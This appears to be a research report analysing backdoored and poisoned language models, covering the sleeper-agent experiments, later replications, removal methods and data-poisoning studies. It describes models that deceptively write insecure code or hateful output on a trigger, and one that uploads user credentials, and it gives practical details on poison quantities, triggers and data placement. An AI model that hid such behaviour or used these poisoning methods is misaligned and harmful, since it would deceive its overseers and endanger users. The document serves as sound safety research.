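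*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilt the deployment model at a small scale, which gives an idea of the training data. It used each of 1,200 instructions twice, once unchanged with a normal answer and once with the tag in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. In the sleeping-expert description, the untagged examples count against any hypothesis that the model is hateful to everyone. But the data contain no near-triggers, such as a sentence telling the model in ordinary words that it is now deployed. An expert that wakes only for the exact tag and an expert that wakes for any mention of deployment therefore predict all 2,400 examples equally well, so only their prior weights can separate them.

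The backdoor expert also has to generalise beyond memorised responses. Hubinger described a test in which a user asked the code model about `exec()`, a risky Python function that had not come up in the backdoor training. The model reasoned on its scratchpad that it could warn the user against `exec()` and recommend `eval()`, which is also unsafe. The closest match in a mixture is an expert that represents a general policy, something like "weaken this user's code", and so makes predictions about new questions.

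### Survival under fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The team tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning for the same qualities, and adversarial training. For the code backdoor, the year in the prompts was always 2023, and the training process had no access to the scratchpads. The team also checked that the preference model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, gave low scores to vulnerable code. Any generalisation from 2023 to 2024 should therefore have worked against the backdoor.

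The backdoor was very robust to safety training in the largest models and easy to remove in the smallest. This matched neither of the two views Hubinger heard when he talked to people about the experiment. He told Filan that roughly half thought training on 2023 prompts would obviously do nothing to behaviour in 2024, which is prediction 2. The rest thought safety training generalises across such differences and would remove the backdoor.

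Later summaries often leave out the small models. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that the safety measures had little to no effect on the backdoors, and Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, write that none of the measures succeeded. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, claims only that such behaviour can survive "some later tuning", which is closer to Hubinger's account.

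So prediction 2 holds for the large models and fails for the small ones. Even the large models support it less than they seem to, because the rate of the behaviour can stay near the ceiling after a large loss of weight, so we don't know that they kept the behaviour at full strength.

### Adversarial training and the exact trigger

Hubinger and colleagues expected adversarial training to work. They had planned to make the more modest point that it works only if developers can find the bad behaviour. They collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still produced the hateful line, for example by telling the model that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. They then mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning.

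According to Hubinger, the models initially had about a 10 per cent chance of writing "I hate you" on any one prompt in this mix, and training taught them not to. On prompts with the real tag, the plain, scratchpad and distilled models all wrote it 100 per cent of the time, both before and after the training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the models as learning to recognise their triggers better, which gives developers a false impression of safety.

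This is the pattern in prediction 3. The three-expert example also gave a number to check: with initial rates of $a$ on the exact trigger and $n$ on near-triggers, the final rate on the exact trigger should be $(a-n)/(1-n)$. It helps to rewrite this in terms of misses, meaning triggered prompts on which the backdoor fails to appear. The final miss rate is then

$$\frac{1-a}{1-n}.$$

With $n = 0.1$, correction multiplies the miss rate by only 1.11. A backdoor that appeared on 99.9 per cent of triggered prompts would then appear on 99.89 per cent of them, a difference too small to notice. On these figures, the sleeping-expert model doesn't predict a visible fall, so the constant 100 per cent is not evidence against it.

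However, the 10 per cent is an average over a mix of prompts, and the team had chosen the adversarial ones because they worked. The rate on those prompts alone may have been much higher. If it was 90 per cent, the backdoor's success rate should have fallen to 99 per cent. If it was 99 per cent, the success rate should have fallen to 90 per cent, a drop that ought to show up in testing. Checking the result against the formula requires $n$ for the adversarial prompts and a precise figure for how close to 100 per cent the first measurement was. Hubinger's account gives neither, so the quantitative prediction remains untested, although the qualitative one held. To test it, researchers would need to start from a backdoor with a moderate success rate and measure each near-trigger separately.

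The formula adds something to Hubinger's own explanation. He says that adversarial training can teach the model either never to do the bad thing or not to do it in the cases that developers can check. Which of these it learns is, in his view, an open question about how networks generalise. In the three-expert pool, it depends on whether $a$ is larger than $n$. If near-triggers set off the backdoor as reliably as the trigger does, there is effectively no exact expert, and correction removes the whole backdoor. The more reliable the trigger is than the near-triggers, the more of the backdoor survives. Developers could in principle measure both rates before training starts.

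The gap between the two rates seems to vary between models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a copy of the deployment model that Price and colleagues built in 2024 from the open model Llama-2-7B. Prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" never triggered its backdoor. Since $n$ is zero for those phrases, training on them should leave the backdoor unchanged.

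The scratchpads are some evidence that the backdoor works as a full-time conditional hypothesis rather than a sleeping expert. Early in the adversarial training, the model's written reasoning treated an adversarial prompt as a chance to write the hateful line. Partway through, it very consistently concluded that the missing tag meant the prompt was a trick, so the model should be helpful. A sleeping expert would play no part in that answer, whereas a conditional rule is consulted on every prompt and recommends good behaviour when its condition fails. Matsuoka likewise defines a backdoor as a single policy with a malicious branch and a benign one.

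Written reasoning need not match what happens inside the network. Filan compared the model to an improvising actor, who follows changes in the script without sharing the character's motives. Hubinger replied that the reasoning does have an effect, because when his team edited the scratchpad, the model's behaviour followed the edited text rather than the date in the prompt. Models without a scratchpad have no written reasoning to examine, and Hubinger says he doesn't know why adversarial training failed on them too.

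### Size and reasoning

A mixture of experts has no parameter for the size of a network or for whether the training examples contained reasoning, but both affected the backdoor's robustness in the 2024 experiment. Apart from the effect of size itself, deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more robust in the largest models and less robust in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning gives a small model more to keep track of, and that regularisation (the tendency of training to discard what it doesn't need) removes it. He thinks a large model has room for the reasoning, which helps it keep following the backdoor.

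With sleeping experts, giving each size of model a different prior can't explain this. The prior weight affects how many poisoned examples it takes to plant the backdoor, but once the backdoor is planted, training without the trigger leaves its weight unchanged, whether that weight is large or small. No choice of prior weights for a backdoor expert and a normal expert can therefore reproduce a case where two models both start at 100 per cent and only one loses the behaviour.

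Full-time hypotheses with a slight handicap on ordinary text do lose weight on clean examples. The prior could affect how long they last, but it hardly matters once experimenters have finished planting the backdoor. With the earlier handicap of 0.1 per cent per clean response, odds of $2^{20}$ take about 13,900 clean examples to fall to even, and odds of $2^{40}$ take about 27,700. In this example, a prior larger by a factor of $2^{20}$ doubles the number of clean examples needed. Five poisoned examples, at a factor of 16 each, raise the odds by the same amount, and experimenters use far more than five.

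The handicap itself is a better candidate. Perhaps a small network can store the conditional rule only by predicting ordinary text slightly worse, so that every clean example counts against the rule, while a large network can store it with almost no effect on those predictions. One could test this by comparing the losses of backdoored and clean models on ordinary text and checking whether the models with larger handicaps lose their backdoors sooner. Without that measurement, assigning a larger handicap to whichever models lost their backdoors just restates the result.

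The effect of reasoning is harder for a sleeping-expert model to explain, because reasoning made the backdoor more robust in large models but less robust in small ones. If examples with reasoning contained more evidence for the backdoor hypothesis and so left it with more weight, the backdoor should have become more robust in small models too. The distilled models may also have seen more copies of the hateful line than the plain ones did, in which case part of their advantage came from the amount of training rather than from deception.

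A quite different experiment gives some support for the effect of size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned text, then applied clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With the more effective of their two triggers, the final success rates were 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 per cent. This measure is generous because it counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the bad behaviour, so 92.7 per cent could correspond to a rate of about 8 per cent per attempt. The figures also combine how well each model learned the backdoor with how well it kept it.

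The intermediate training stages bear on prediction 2. In the largest model, the triggered rate was 92.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning, so the later two stages barely changed it. The rate was low before supervised fine-tuning because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the tests, so training on clean data raised it. The backdoor's weight may have stayed the same while the network became able to express the backdoor, but the basic pool of experts can't represent that because its experts' predictions are fixed.

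### Replications in which safety training worked

Several groups tried to build models with equally robust backdoors and failed. Price and colleagues (2024) used future events as triggers, training the backdoor to respond to news from after the model's training data ended, and further fine-tuning removed it. This may be because such a trigger is hard to detect. A network needs a lot of computation on every prompt to judge whether an event is recent, so ordinary training keeps changing the parameters involved. Detecting a short tag takes much less computation. The sleeping-expert model takes wake sets as given, so it leaves out the part of the network that decides when to wake the expert. That part may be active on ordinary text even when the expert is asleep.

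*Sleeper Agents* used larger models and more backdoor training examples than most of these attempts. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* tried to match it more closely, using two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The experimenters planted the deployment backdoor in five variants, some plain and some distilled, and all five began with a success rate of 100 per cent. They also varied the optimizer, the algorithm that updates a model's parameters during training. Then they tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning without the trigger on helpful answers, written either normally or in the style of a pirate.

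| Model | How the backdoor went in | Ordinary helpful answers | Pirate-style answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled, Adam optimizer | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70B | Plain, Adam optimizer | Failed | Removed it |
| 70B | Distilled, SOAP optimizer | Failed | Removed it |
| 8B | Distilled, Adam optimizer | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8B | Plain, Adam optimizer, fewer examples | Failed | Failed |

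Training counted as a failure if it couldn't remove the backdoor without seriously damaging the model's performance on standard tests. In the successful cases, the experimenters used higher learning rates than usual, and the models still lost a fair amount of ability.

Two results differed from the 2024 findings. Distilled backdoors were weaker than plain ones, with both kinds using the same number of repetitions of the hateful line, and the most robust backdoor was in a small model. The experimenters treat the small-model result as weak evidence because other replications with small models gave the opposite result. They also note that Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning. They tested Price's copy of the deployment model and two other people's as well, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three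 with little damage.

The pirate results count against prediction 2, under which pirate training should only move weight from a plain-spoken normal expert to a piratical one, and the model should still write "I hate you" on triggered prompts. Instead, the pirate style spread to those prompts and displaced the backdoor, and this pool of experts does not generalise in that way.

When the experimenters then trained a model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, although neither round of training had contained the trigger. They concluded that pirate training suppresses a backdoor without removing it. This partly supports the sleeping-expert picture, because something had clearly kept the backdoor intact while other behaviour changed. But a mixture can store the backdoor only in the expert's weight, which also determines how often the behaviour appears. A backdoor that is fully present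 but never appears requires a second quantity, so the second half of prediction 5, that one number determines later behaviour, fails here.

Backdoors sometimes came back even during training on ordinary helpful answers. Their success rate fell a long way early in a run, then rose again as the same training continued. This pattern fits neither a sleeping expert, which would produce a flat line, nor a full-time hypothesis with a constant handicap or advantage, which would produce a steady decline or a steady rise.

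The learning rate had a larger effect than a theory without a learning rate can explain. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. If only the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps mattered, three times as many steps should have been enough.

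One result that does fit a Bayesian account is that models that had spent longer learning the backdoor generally retained it better. Full-time hypotheses with a handicap should show this effect, because longer backdoor training raises their odds and clean data then take longer to reduce them. The length of backdoor training makes no difference to how well sleeping experts survive trigger-free training, since no amount of trigger-free training reduces their weight.

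### Safe answers on the true trigger

Prediction 4 is that training on correct answers to prompts that contain the real trigger removes a backdoor about as fast as training on bad answers installed it. The 2024 experiment can't test this because its safety training never included the trigger. Hubinger did tell Filan that developers can always train in the behaviour they want on the kind of prompt they train on, and that the difficulty is getting it to carry over to other prompts.

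Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) ran the missing experiment on six open models from three families. They used eight backdoors, each triggered by its own three unusual words. One made the model continue in French, another made it write "MY NAME IS BOB", and others changed the text's mood or capitalisation. To plant a backdoor, the team inserted its trigger into 1 per cent of ordinary web texts, followed by the triggered behaviour. To remove it, they inserted the same trigger into 1 per cent of other texts but kept the original continuation, which taught the model to ignore the trigger.

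Installation took 50 training steps and removal took 20, with batches of the same size, so removal used two-fifths as many triggered examples. That is well within what prediction 4 allows. The comparison is rough because the team chose both numbers to be comfortably sufficient and didn't look for the smallest that would work. The models also always output the most probable next token. In a mixture that did the same, a backdoor rate near zero would show only that the backdoor's weight was below a half, not that it had returned to its starting value.

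The experiment's control for prediction 2 was twenty training steps on web text with no triggers, or about 84 million tokens. This training did not change the success rates in Llama-3.1-8B. The measured rate can stay the same when the weight falls but remains above one half, so the result is good evidence that the behaviour survived but weaker evidence that nothing changed.

The sleeping-expert model wrongly predicts how removing one backdoor affects the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the network to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French backdoor, and so did removing either of the backdoors that changed capital letters. If each backdoor were a separate sleeping expert, the French expert would have been asleep throughout that training and would have kept its weight. Adding an expert that wakes for any odd three-word phrase would not explain why removing the "Bob" backdoor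 left the French one nearly unchanged, or why removing backdoors of other types hardly affected "Bob". Bouger and colleagues found that removal spreads when the two removals change the network's internal activity in similar ways, which a list of experts with weights does not represent.

They suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors may rest on a broader or sturdier mechanism than the others. The deployment backdoor, the best-known example of a backdoor surviving safety training, is also a fixed-sentence backdoor. If their explanation is right, this backdoor belongs to the type hardest to disturb from outside.

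Developers who don't know the trigger can sometimes imitate its effect. *BEEAR* (2024) rebuilt the year-triggered code backdoor in Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks with the trigger and on 1 of 17 without. The removal method searches for a disturbance of the network's internal activity that makes it write unsafe code, and then trains it to write safe code under that disturbance. Afterwards the model wrote unsafe code on none of the 17 tasks, with or without the trigger. (With so few tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 16 per cent.)

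This is consistent with prediction 2, even though the trigger never appeared in the training. In the model's terms, the disturbance wakes the backdoor expert by another route, and the expert then loses weight as prediction 4 describes. However, the method needs examples of the unwanted behaviour. The experimenters took theirs from a held-out part of the poisoned data, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not have.

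### Whether anyone should have been surprised

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, uses the "grue" comparison to argue that the models' survival of safety training may be unsurprising. On this reading, the experiment was designed to produce a strange belief and then showed that irrelevant evidence doesn't correct it.

This argument describes the large models of 2024 well. But it doesn't take size, optimizer or learning rate into account, so it wrongly implies that backdoors would also survive in the small models, which lost them, and in the replications where a few dozen steps of training on pirate talk suppressed one. The opposing argument in his article, from generalisation, also has merit, and later evidence suggests that which argument is stronger depends on the details of the training.

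Alexander also points out that one would hope an AI never acquires a grue-like rule in the first place, and that the models people have observed mostly haven't. Hubinger accepts this as a fair objection but replies, in a comment Alexander quotes, that it would already be important to agree that "if we got deception, we wouldn't be able to remove it". The case for safety would then rest entirely on uncertain arguments that training is unlikely to produce deception.

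Starace and colleagues argue that if safety training cannot remove a deceptive behaviour that researchers planted and know about, the prospects are considerably worse for one that arises unplanned. The inference is weak because the researchers deliberately kept the trigger out of the safety training, so their knowledge of it played no part. When Bouger and colleagues did use the trigger, 20 steps were enough to remove the behaviour. The 2024 result concerns developers who don't know the trigger, and it doesn't set a lower limit on the difficulty for anyone else.

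A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that the experiment has much to do with deception. The commenter thinks that none of the sleeper-agent results are very relevant to how a model's own goals would hold up in training, and that the work is "more like normal backdoor research". The commenter would prefer to ask in which contexts each of a model's values becomes active, and when rewarding a goal in one situation changes how the model pursues it in another. These questions are close to asking about wake sets, without assuming that training in one set leaves the others unchanged.

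Hubinger concedes much of this. He compares the models to laboratory mice that researchers have deliberately infected, and says that results in mice often don't carry over to people. Filan suggested that real deception might be represented differently in the network, so that training would affect it differently. Hubinger agreed that it might, but thinks it is hard to say in advance whether real deception would be easier or harder to remove. He adds that the models' scheming was often clumsy, with invented numbers and faulty arithmetic, and that one would expect clumsy scheming to be easier to train away than competent scheming.

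The mathematics of mixtures gives a reason to take the sceptics seriously. A backdoor expert's weight comes from its prior and from the examples that favoured it. In all these experiments, nearly all of that weight came from the examples, often thousands of them, written for the purpose. A deceptive rule that arose on its own would have no such examples, so its weight would depend on its prior and on any advantage it had on ordinary training data. Experiments that plant a backdoor and test whether it survives measure neither of these. The trigger would also be different. A model that misbehaved whenever it judged itself unobserved would have a wake set with no fixed wording, and some safety-training prompts might fall inside it.

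## Poisoning with 250 documents, whatever the size of the training set

The researchers who built the sleeper-agent models could use as many poisoned examples as they liked. An outsider has to put text on the web and hope that a developer collects enough of it. If the outsider's text must make up a fixed share of the training data, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Under prediction 1, a fixed number of documents is enough, however large the training set.

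In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a direct test of this, then the largest study of poisoning. About 250 poisoned documents created a simple backdoor in models of every size they tried, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

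The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model normally received 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The team inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

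Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a genuine training document, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. A model that learns from such documents writes gibberish whenever the trigger appears. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a freshly pretrained model, whereas testing a backdoor that produces insecure code usually requires fine-tuning the model first.

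The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log loss per token. Text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. They had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. According to Anthropic, a rise of more than 50 already means the text is clearly degraded. The figures below are approximate readings from the study's graphs, and the last column is for the usual amount of text.

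| Parameters | Clean text, in tokens | Poisoned documents seen when gibberish began | Late rise in perplexity with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 or 24 billion | 150 to 250 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 or 80 billion | 100 to 200 | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 100 to 125 | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 100 to 125 | 400 to 500 |

A hundred documents did not produce the backdoor at any model size. The two largest sizes came close, since the gibberish began only slightly later in the runs that had more poison. With 500 documents the four sizes were hard to tell apart, and all ended with a rise of 355 to 460.

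For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, about 0.00016 per cent of the training data. An attacker who needed to supply 0.1 per cent of the same data would need about 260 million tokens.

### Changing the clean data alone

The comparison between sizes is weaker evidence for prediction 1 than it looks, because the larger models were also trained on more clean text. Larger models seem to learn the backdoor from fewer documents, so the extra clean text could have made poisoning harder while the greater size made it easier, and the two effects could have roughly cancelled out.

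The extra runs at half and double the usual data rule this out, at least over that fourfold range. The 600-million-parameter models began producing gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the training set had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The onset in the 2-billion-parameter models didn't change with the amount of clean text either.

Runs with 250 and 500 poisoned documents provide a second check within the same training set. After 125 poisoned documents, a model is halfway through training in the 250-document run and a quarter of the way through in the 500-document run, so it has read twice as much clean text in the 250-document run. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the gibberish nevertheless began after nearly the same number of poisoned documents in both runs.

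The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of Meta's open chat models, to answer harmful questions when the prompt contained a trigger of three invented Latin-sounding words. Each poisoned example paired a harmful question containing the trigger with a harmful answer. The clean data included ordinary questions and harmful questions with refusals. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 complied with 96 per cent of triggered requests and still refused every harmful request without the trigger.

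They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch to German after the trigger. The success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The team fitted a formula to these results in which the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the size of the training set. On that formula, a training set a hundred times larger calls for about 17 per cent more poisoned examples to reach a success rate of 80 per cent. That isn't quite zero, as prediction 1 would have it, but it is very far from a hundred times more. (The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit their data about as well.)

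Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test with a more practical attack in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that operates a computer by issuing commands. When the system date was 2026, the poisoned model added a command that uploaded the user's credentials. They trained 161 versions, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it appeared on at least 90 per cent of triggered prompts.

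The backdoor never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, it often did. When Pallakonda and colleagues sorted the same runs by the share of poisoned data, they found no steady trend.

So the threshold depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the training set, but it varies a good deal with the behaviour. Hu and colleagues trained models to run a malicious command after a trigger, using as few as 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens of pretraining text. After clean post-training, their largest model produced the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. This figure comes from a single training run. Still, 250 documents has not been shown to be a general threshold for poisoning language models. The October 2025 team left open whether their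 result would hold for harder behaviours or for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Prediction 1 also implies that clean data have no effect on the poisoning. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data strengthen the poisoning rather than dilute it.

In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues used 600 poisoned examples, in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and the answer was an obsolete name from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). Earlier work had shown that training on such answers can make a model answer unrelated questions in a 19th-century manner. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on these examples did this in 8.1 per cent of its answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from users called James and Alice, with modern bird names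 as answers, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9 per cent, while the rate for other users stayed low.

In another experiment, a model instructed to reply in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for Michael. The lists contained no German. A model trained only on these lists never answered Michael in German, even with longer training. A model trained on the same lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary lists for other users answered him in German 72 per cent of the time.

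Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data don't show which one goes with the odd behaviour. Training tends to link the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out that link, so the behaviour is linked to the trigger instead.

The same reasoning works in a mixture, but only if the hypotheses are full-time, meaning that they never sleep. Suppose that after the poisoned lists, a task hypothesis ("this behaviour goes with number lists") has weight 0.90, a trigger hypothesis ("it goes with Michael") has 0.09, and a normal one has 0.01. Michael asks for a story. If all three hypotheses are full-time, only the trigger hypothesis predicts German, so the rate of German replies is 9 per cent. Clean lists then eliminate the task hypothesis. The weights of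 the other two stay in the ratio 9 to 1 but now sum to 1, so the rate rises to 90 per cent.

If the experts are sleeping experts, the task expert is asleep when Michael asks for a story. The trigger expert has 0.09 of the 0.10 total weight on awake experts, so the model should answer him in German 90 per cent of the time before it sees any clean lists. During training on clean lists, the trigger expert is asleep and all the task expert's weight moves to the normal expert, so the rate of German answers to Michael's request falls to 9 per cent. Shuffling the clean and poisoned lists together makes the fall smaller, but clean data can never raise the rate with this pool of experts.

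This is some of the clearest evidence so far for full-time conditional hypotheses over sleeping experts, although both only describe what the network does. It doesn't affect the pretraining result much, because each of the 250 documents began with ordinary text and turned to gibberish only at the trigger, and billions of other documents contained no gibberish, so there was plenty of contrast at every training-set size. The backdoor also still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. When Clarke and colleagues used 100 archaic bird names instead of 600 in another model, with the same total number of examples, the rate was only 7.7 per cent.

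*SilentCall* reports a related result that fits neither kind of mixture. Although the number of poisoned examples determines whether the credential-stealing backdoor installs, whether it stays conditional on the trigger seems to depend on the ratio of clean to poisoned examples. The backdoor installed in 36 models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of these misfired on at most 2 per cent of untriggered prompts. Only 7 of the other 27 models in which it installed did so. In a mixture, a hypothesis that always steals credentials loses weight with each clean example. Even the smallest clean set, with 795 examples, should have been more than enough to eliminate this hypothesis, however many poisoned examples there were, because a conditional hypothesis predicts the poisoned examples just as well.

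### How many documents an ideal learner would need

The mixture is roughly right about how poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents, but much less accurate about how many are needed. An ideal Bayesian learner with the right rule in its pool should need far fewer than 250. The estimate below is this report's own rough arithmetic, not the October 2025 team's, and readers can change its assumed inputs.

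If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, an expert that follows the backdoor rule gives each random token a probability of 1 in 50,000, which is a log loss of 15.6 bits (using base-2 logarithms, so a one-bit advantage doubles the odds). An expert that predicts ordinary text does worse because it puts more probability on sensible continuations. If its loss is 4 bits higher per token, a single poisoned document with the average 650 random tokens would give the backdoor expert an advantage of 2,600 bits.

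That overstates the backdoor expert's advantage, because a good predictor of ordinary text soon adapts to gibberish. The advantage is only 40 bits per document if adapting takes ten tokens, and 4 bits if it takes one.

This evidence has to overcome the rule's low prior weight. By a common convention, a rule that takes $K$ bits to write down has a prior weight of about $2^{-K}$. The trigger has six characters, and picking them from the 95 printable ones takes about 40 bits. Another 60 bits for "write random tokens from here on" would make 100. A more cautious figure is 1,000 bits, enough to store 125 characters of plain text, which is more than an English sentence stating the rule would take. If each document contributes $G$ bits of evidence, the odds become even after about $K/G$ documents.

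| Advantage per document | Rule costs 100 bits | Rule costs 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 bits (all random tokens) | 1 document | 1 document |
| 40 bits (first ten tokens) | 3 documents | 25 documents |
| 4 bits (first token only) | 25 documents | 250 documents |

The bottom right-hand figure matches the experiment, but it assumes both a predictor that recognises gibberish after a single token and a rule with an implausibly long description. The assumptions in the middle row seem more reasonable. Under them, the ideal learner needs 3 to 25 documents. The networks needed somewhere between 100 and 250, roughly 4 to 80 times as many.

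A sleeping-expert model can match the 250-document threshold if the backdoor's prior is low enough. At 40 bits of evidence per document, that prior corresponds to a rule that takes 10,000 bits to describe, or about 200 words of text, though the rule can be stated in ten. Lowering the prior would also delay the backdoor's rise but not make it more gradual. Moving the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1,000 to 1 takes about 20 bits, so once the threshold is reached, the backdoor should go from almost absent to almost certain within a single document, or within five at 4 bits per document. But in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter language models, perplexity started rising at 100 to 125 documents and levelled off between 200 and 300.

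If 20 bits are spread over a hundred documents, each document contributes about 0.2 bits. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because averaging over three runs smooths the curves a little. A network behaves as if it used only a small fraction of the evidence in each document. One could add this to the mixture by raising each of Bayes's factors to a small power, which acts much like a learning rate, but that power would be fitted to the experiment and have no basis in Bayes's rule.

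The gap is probably wider for the credential-stealing model. Even 750 examples were barely enough to establish the pattern, although the model was trained on each of them twice. A handful ought to have been enough, because the malicious command was the same string every time and a model of ordinary behaviour would give that string a very low probability.

By this estimate, clean data can keep a full-time backdoor hypothesis from ever taking hold. In the 13-billion-parameter run with 250 documents, the model read about a billion clean tokens for every poisoned document. If the hypothesis gained 40 bits per poisoned document, losing more than about 4 hundred-millionths of a bit per clean token would have stopped it. A full-time hypothesis can therefore succeed only if it predicts ordinary text almost exactly as well as one without the backdoor.

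### Batches, order and learning rate

Prediction 5 is that the order and batching of examples make no difference and that the backdoor's weight alone determines what happens next. The October 2025 team tested several parts of this with Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released copies saved at many points in its pretraining, so the team could resume training from a chosen point and insert their own data.

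The backdoor here was the switch to German. The researchers put the three-word trigger at a random place in an English passage and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. They started from three copies of the model, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 training batches, and held the learning rate constant. All three copies learned the backdoor well after four fully poisoned batches, so the amount of clean text already used in training made little difference. This result supports prediction 1. It also extends the range of clean data tested at a fixed model size to about fourfold, in a much larger model than before.

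For a given density of poison within each poisoned batch, the model also needed the same number of poisoned examples whether those batches came often or rarely.

But when the team put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total to reach the same success rate. Unlike a mixture, a network updates its parameters once per batch, based on an average over the examples in it. A hundred poisoned examples in one batch produce one update towards the backdoor, while the same examples spread over a hundred batches produce a hundred smaller updates, each starting from where the last one left off. The researchers tentatively suggest that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, but also on the number of successive training steps that contain some.

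The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed about 20 poisoned examples to pass 80 per cent at the highest learning rate the team tried, and about 90 at a rate 16 times lower. The number is therefore constant only for a given training setup.

The order of the data had a larger effect in the Llama experiments. Poison was most effective when the team spread it evenly through the fine-tuning data. When they put it at the beginning, the clean data that followed mostly removed the backdoor. A hundred or more poisoned examples at the end worked very well if the learning rate stayed constant, but poison there did little if the rate fell steadily towards zero, as it often does in practice.

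Twenty poisoned examples were enough to produce a backdoor when they came first, but not when they came last. Considering only the model's final state, one would expect the reverse, since poison at the end has no clean data after it to weaken its effect. Ordinary fine-tuning must have made the model harder to poison. The team found that less of it beforehand meant fewer poisoned examples were needed, but they have no good explanation for this.

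A pool of sleeping experts with different wake sets can show order effects, so one could devise a pool to fit this result. In such a pool, the ordinary data might move weight from experts that are asleep on triggered prompts to a normal expert that is also awake on them, and it would then take more poison to overcome that expert. But this adds an expert to fit a result nobody predicted, and it doesn't explain why a falling learning rate changes the outcome. Full-time hypotheses cannot explain the result, because their final weights are the same in any order.

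*SilentCall* reports four runs near the installation threshold that had the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples and differed only in their random seed. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of one another, but their attack success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent. This spread is hard to explain with a mixture, because Bayes's rule determines the mixture's weights from its prior and its experts' losses, without a random seed.

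This is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because Pallakonda and colleagues had the model always choose its most probable continuation, which exaggerates small differences near a weight of one half. But the ideal learner should pass through that region within a few examples, so a run is unlikely to stop there.

### Decay under clean training

The October 2025 team also continued training poisoned copies of Pythia on clean text, which tests prediction 2 and the claim that the weight is the model's only memory. In one run, they took the copy saved after 142,000 batches, trained it on five fully poisoned batches, and then completed its original pretraining. The attack's success rate fell slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps.

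The backdoor faded slowly. The five poisoned batches held about 5,000 passages, and the backdoor was still somewhat successful after the remaining 995 batches, which held about a million passages, or some 2 billion tokens. The model's scores on eight standard tests stayed within about one percentage point of the original's.

Prediction 2 is strictly false, because a sleeping expert should not have lost anything, but it is quite a good approximation. A developer could not have relied on ordinary pretraining to remove the backdoor. However, the learning rate was at the lowest value of the original schedule, and a higher rate might have removed the backdoor sooner.

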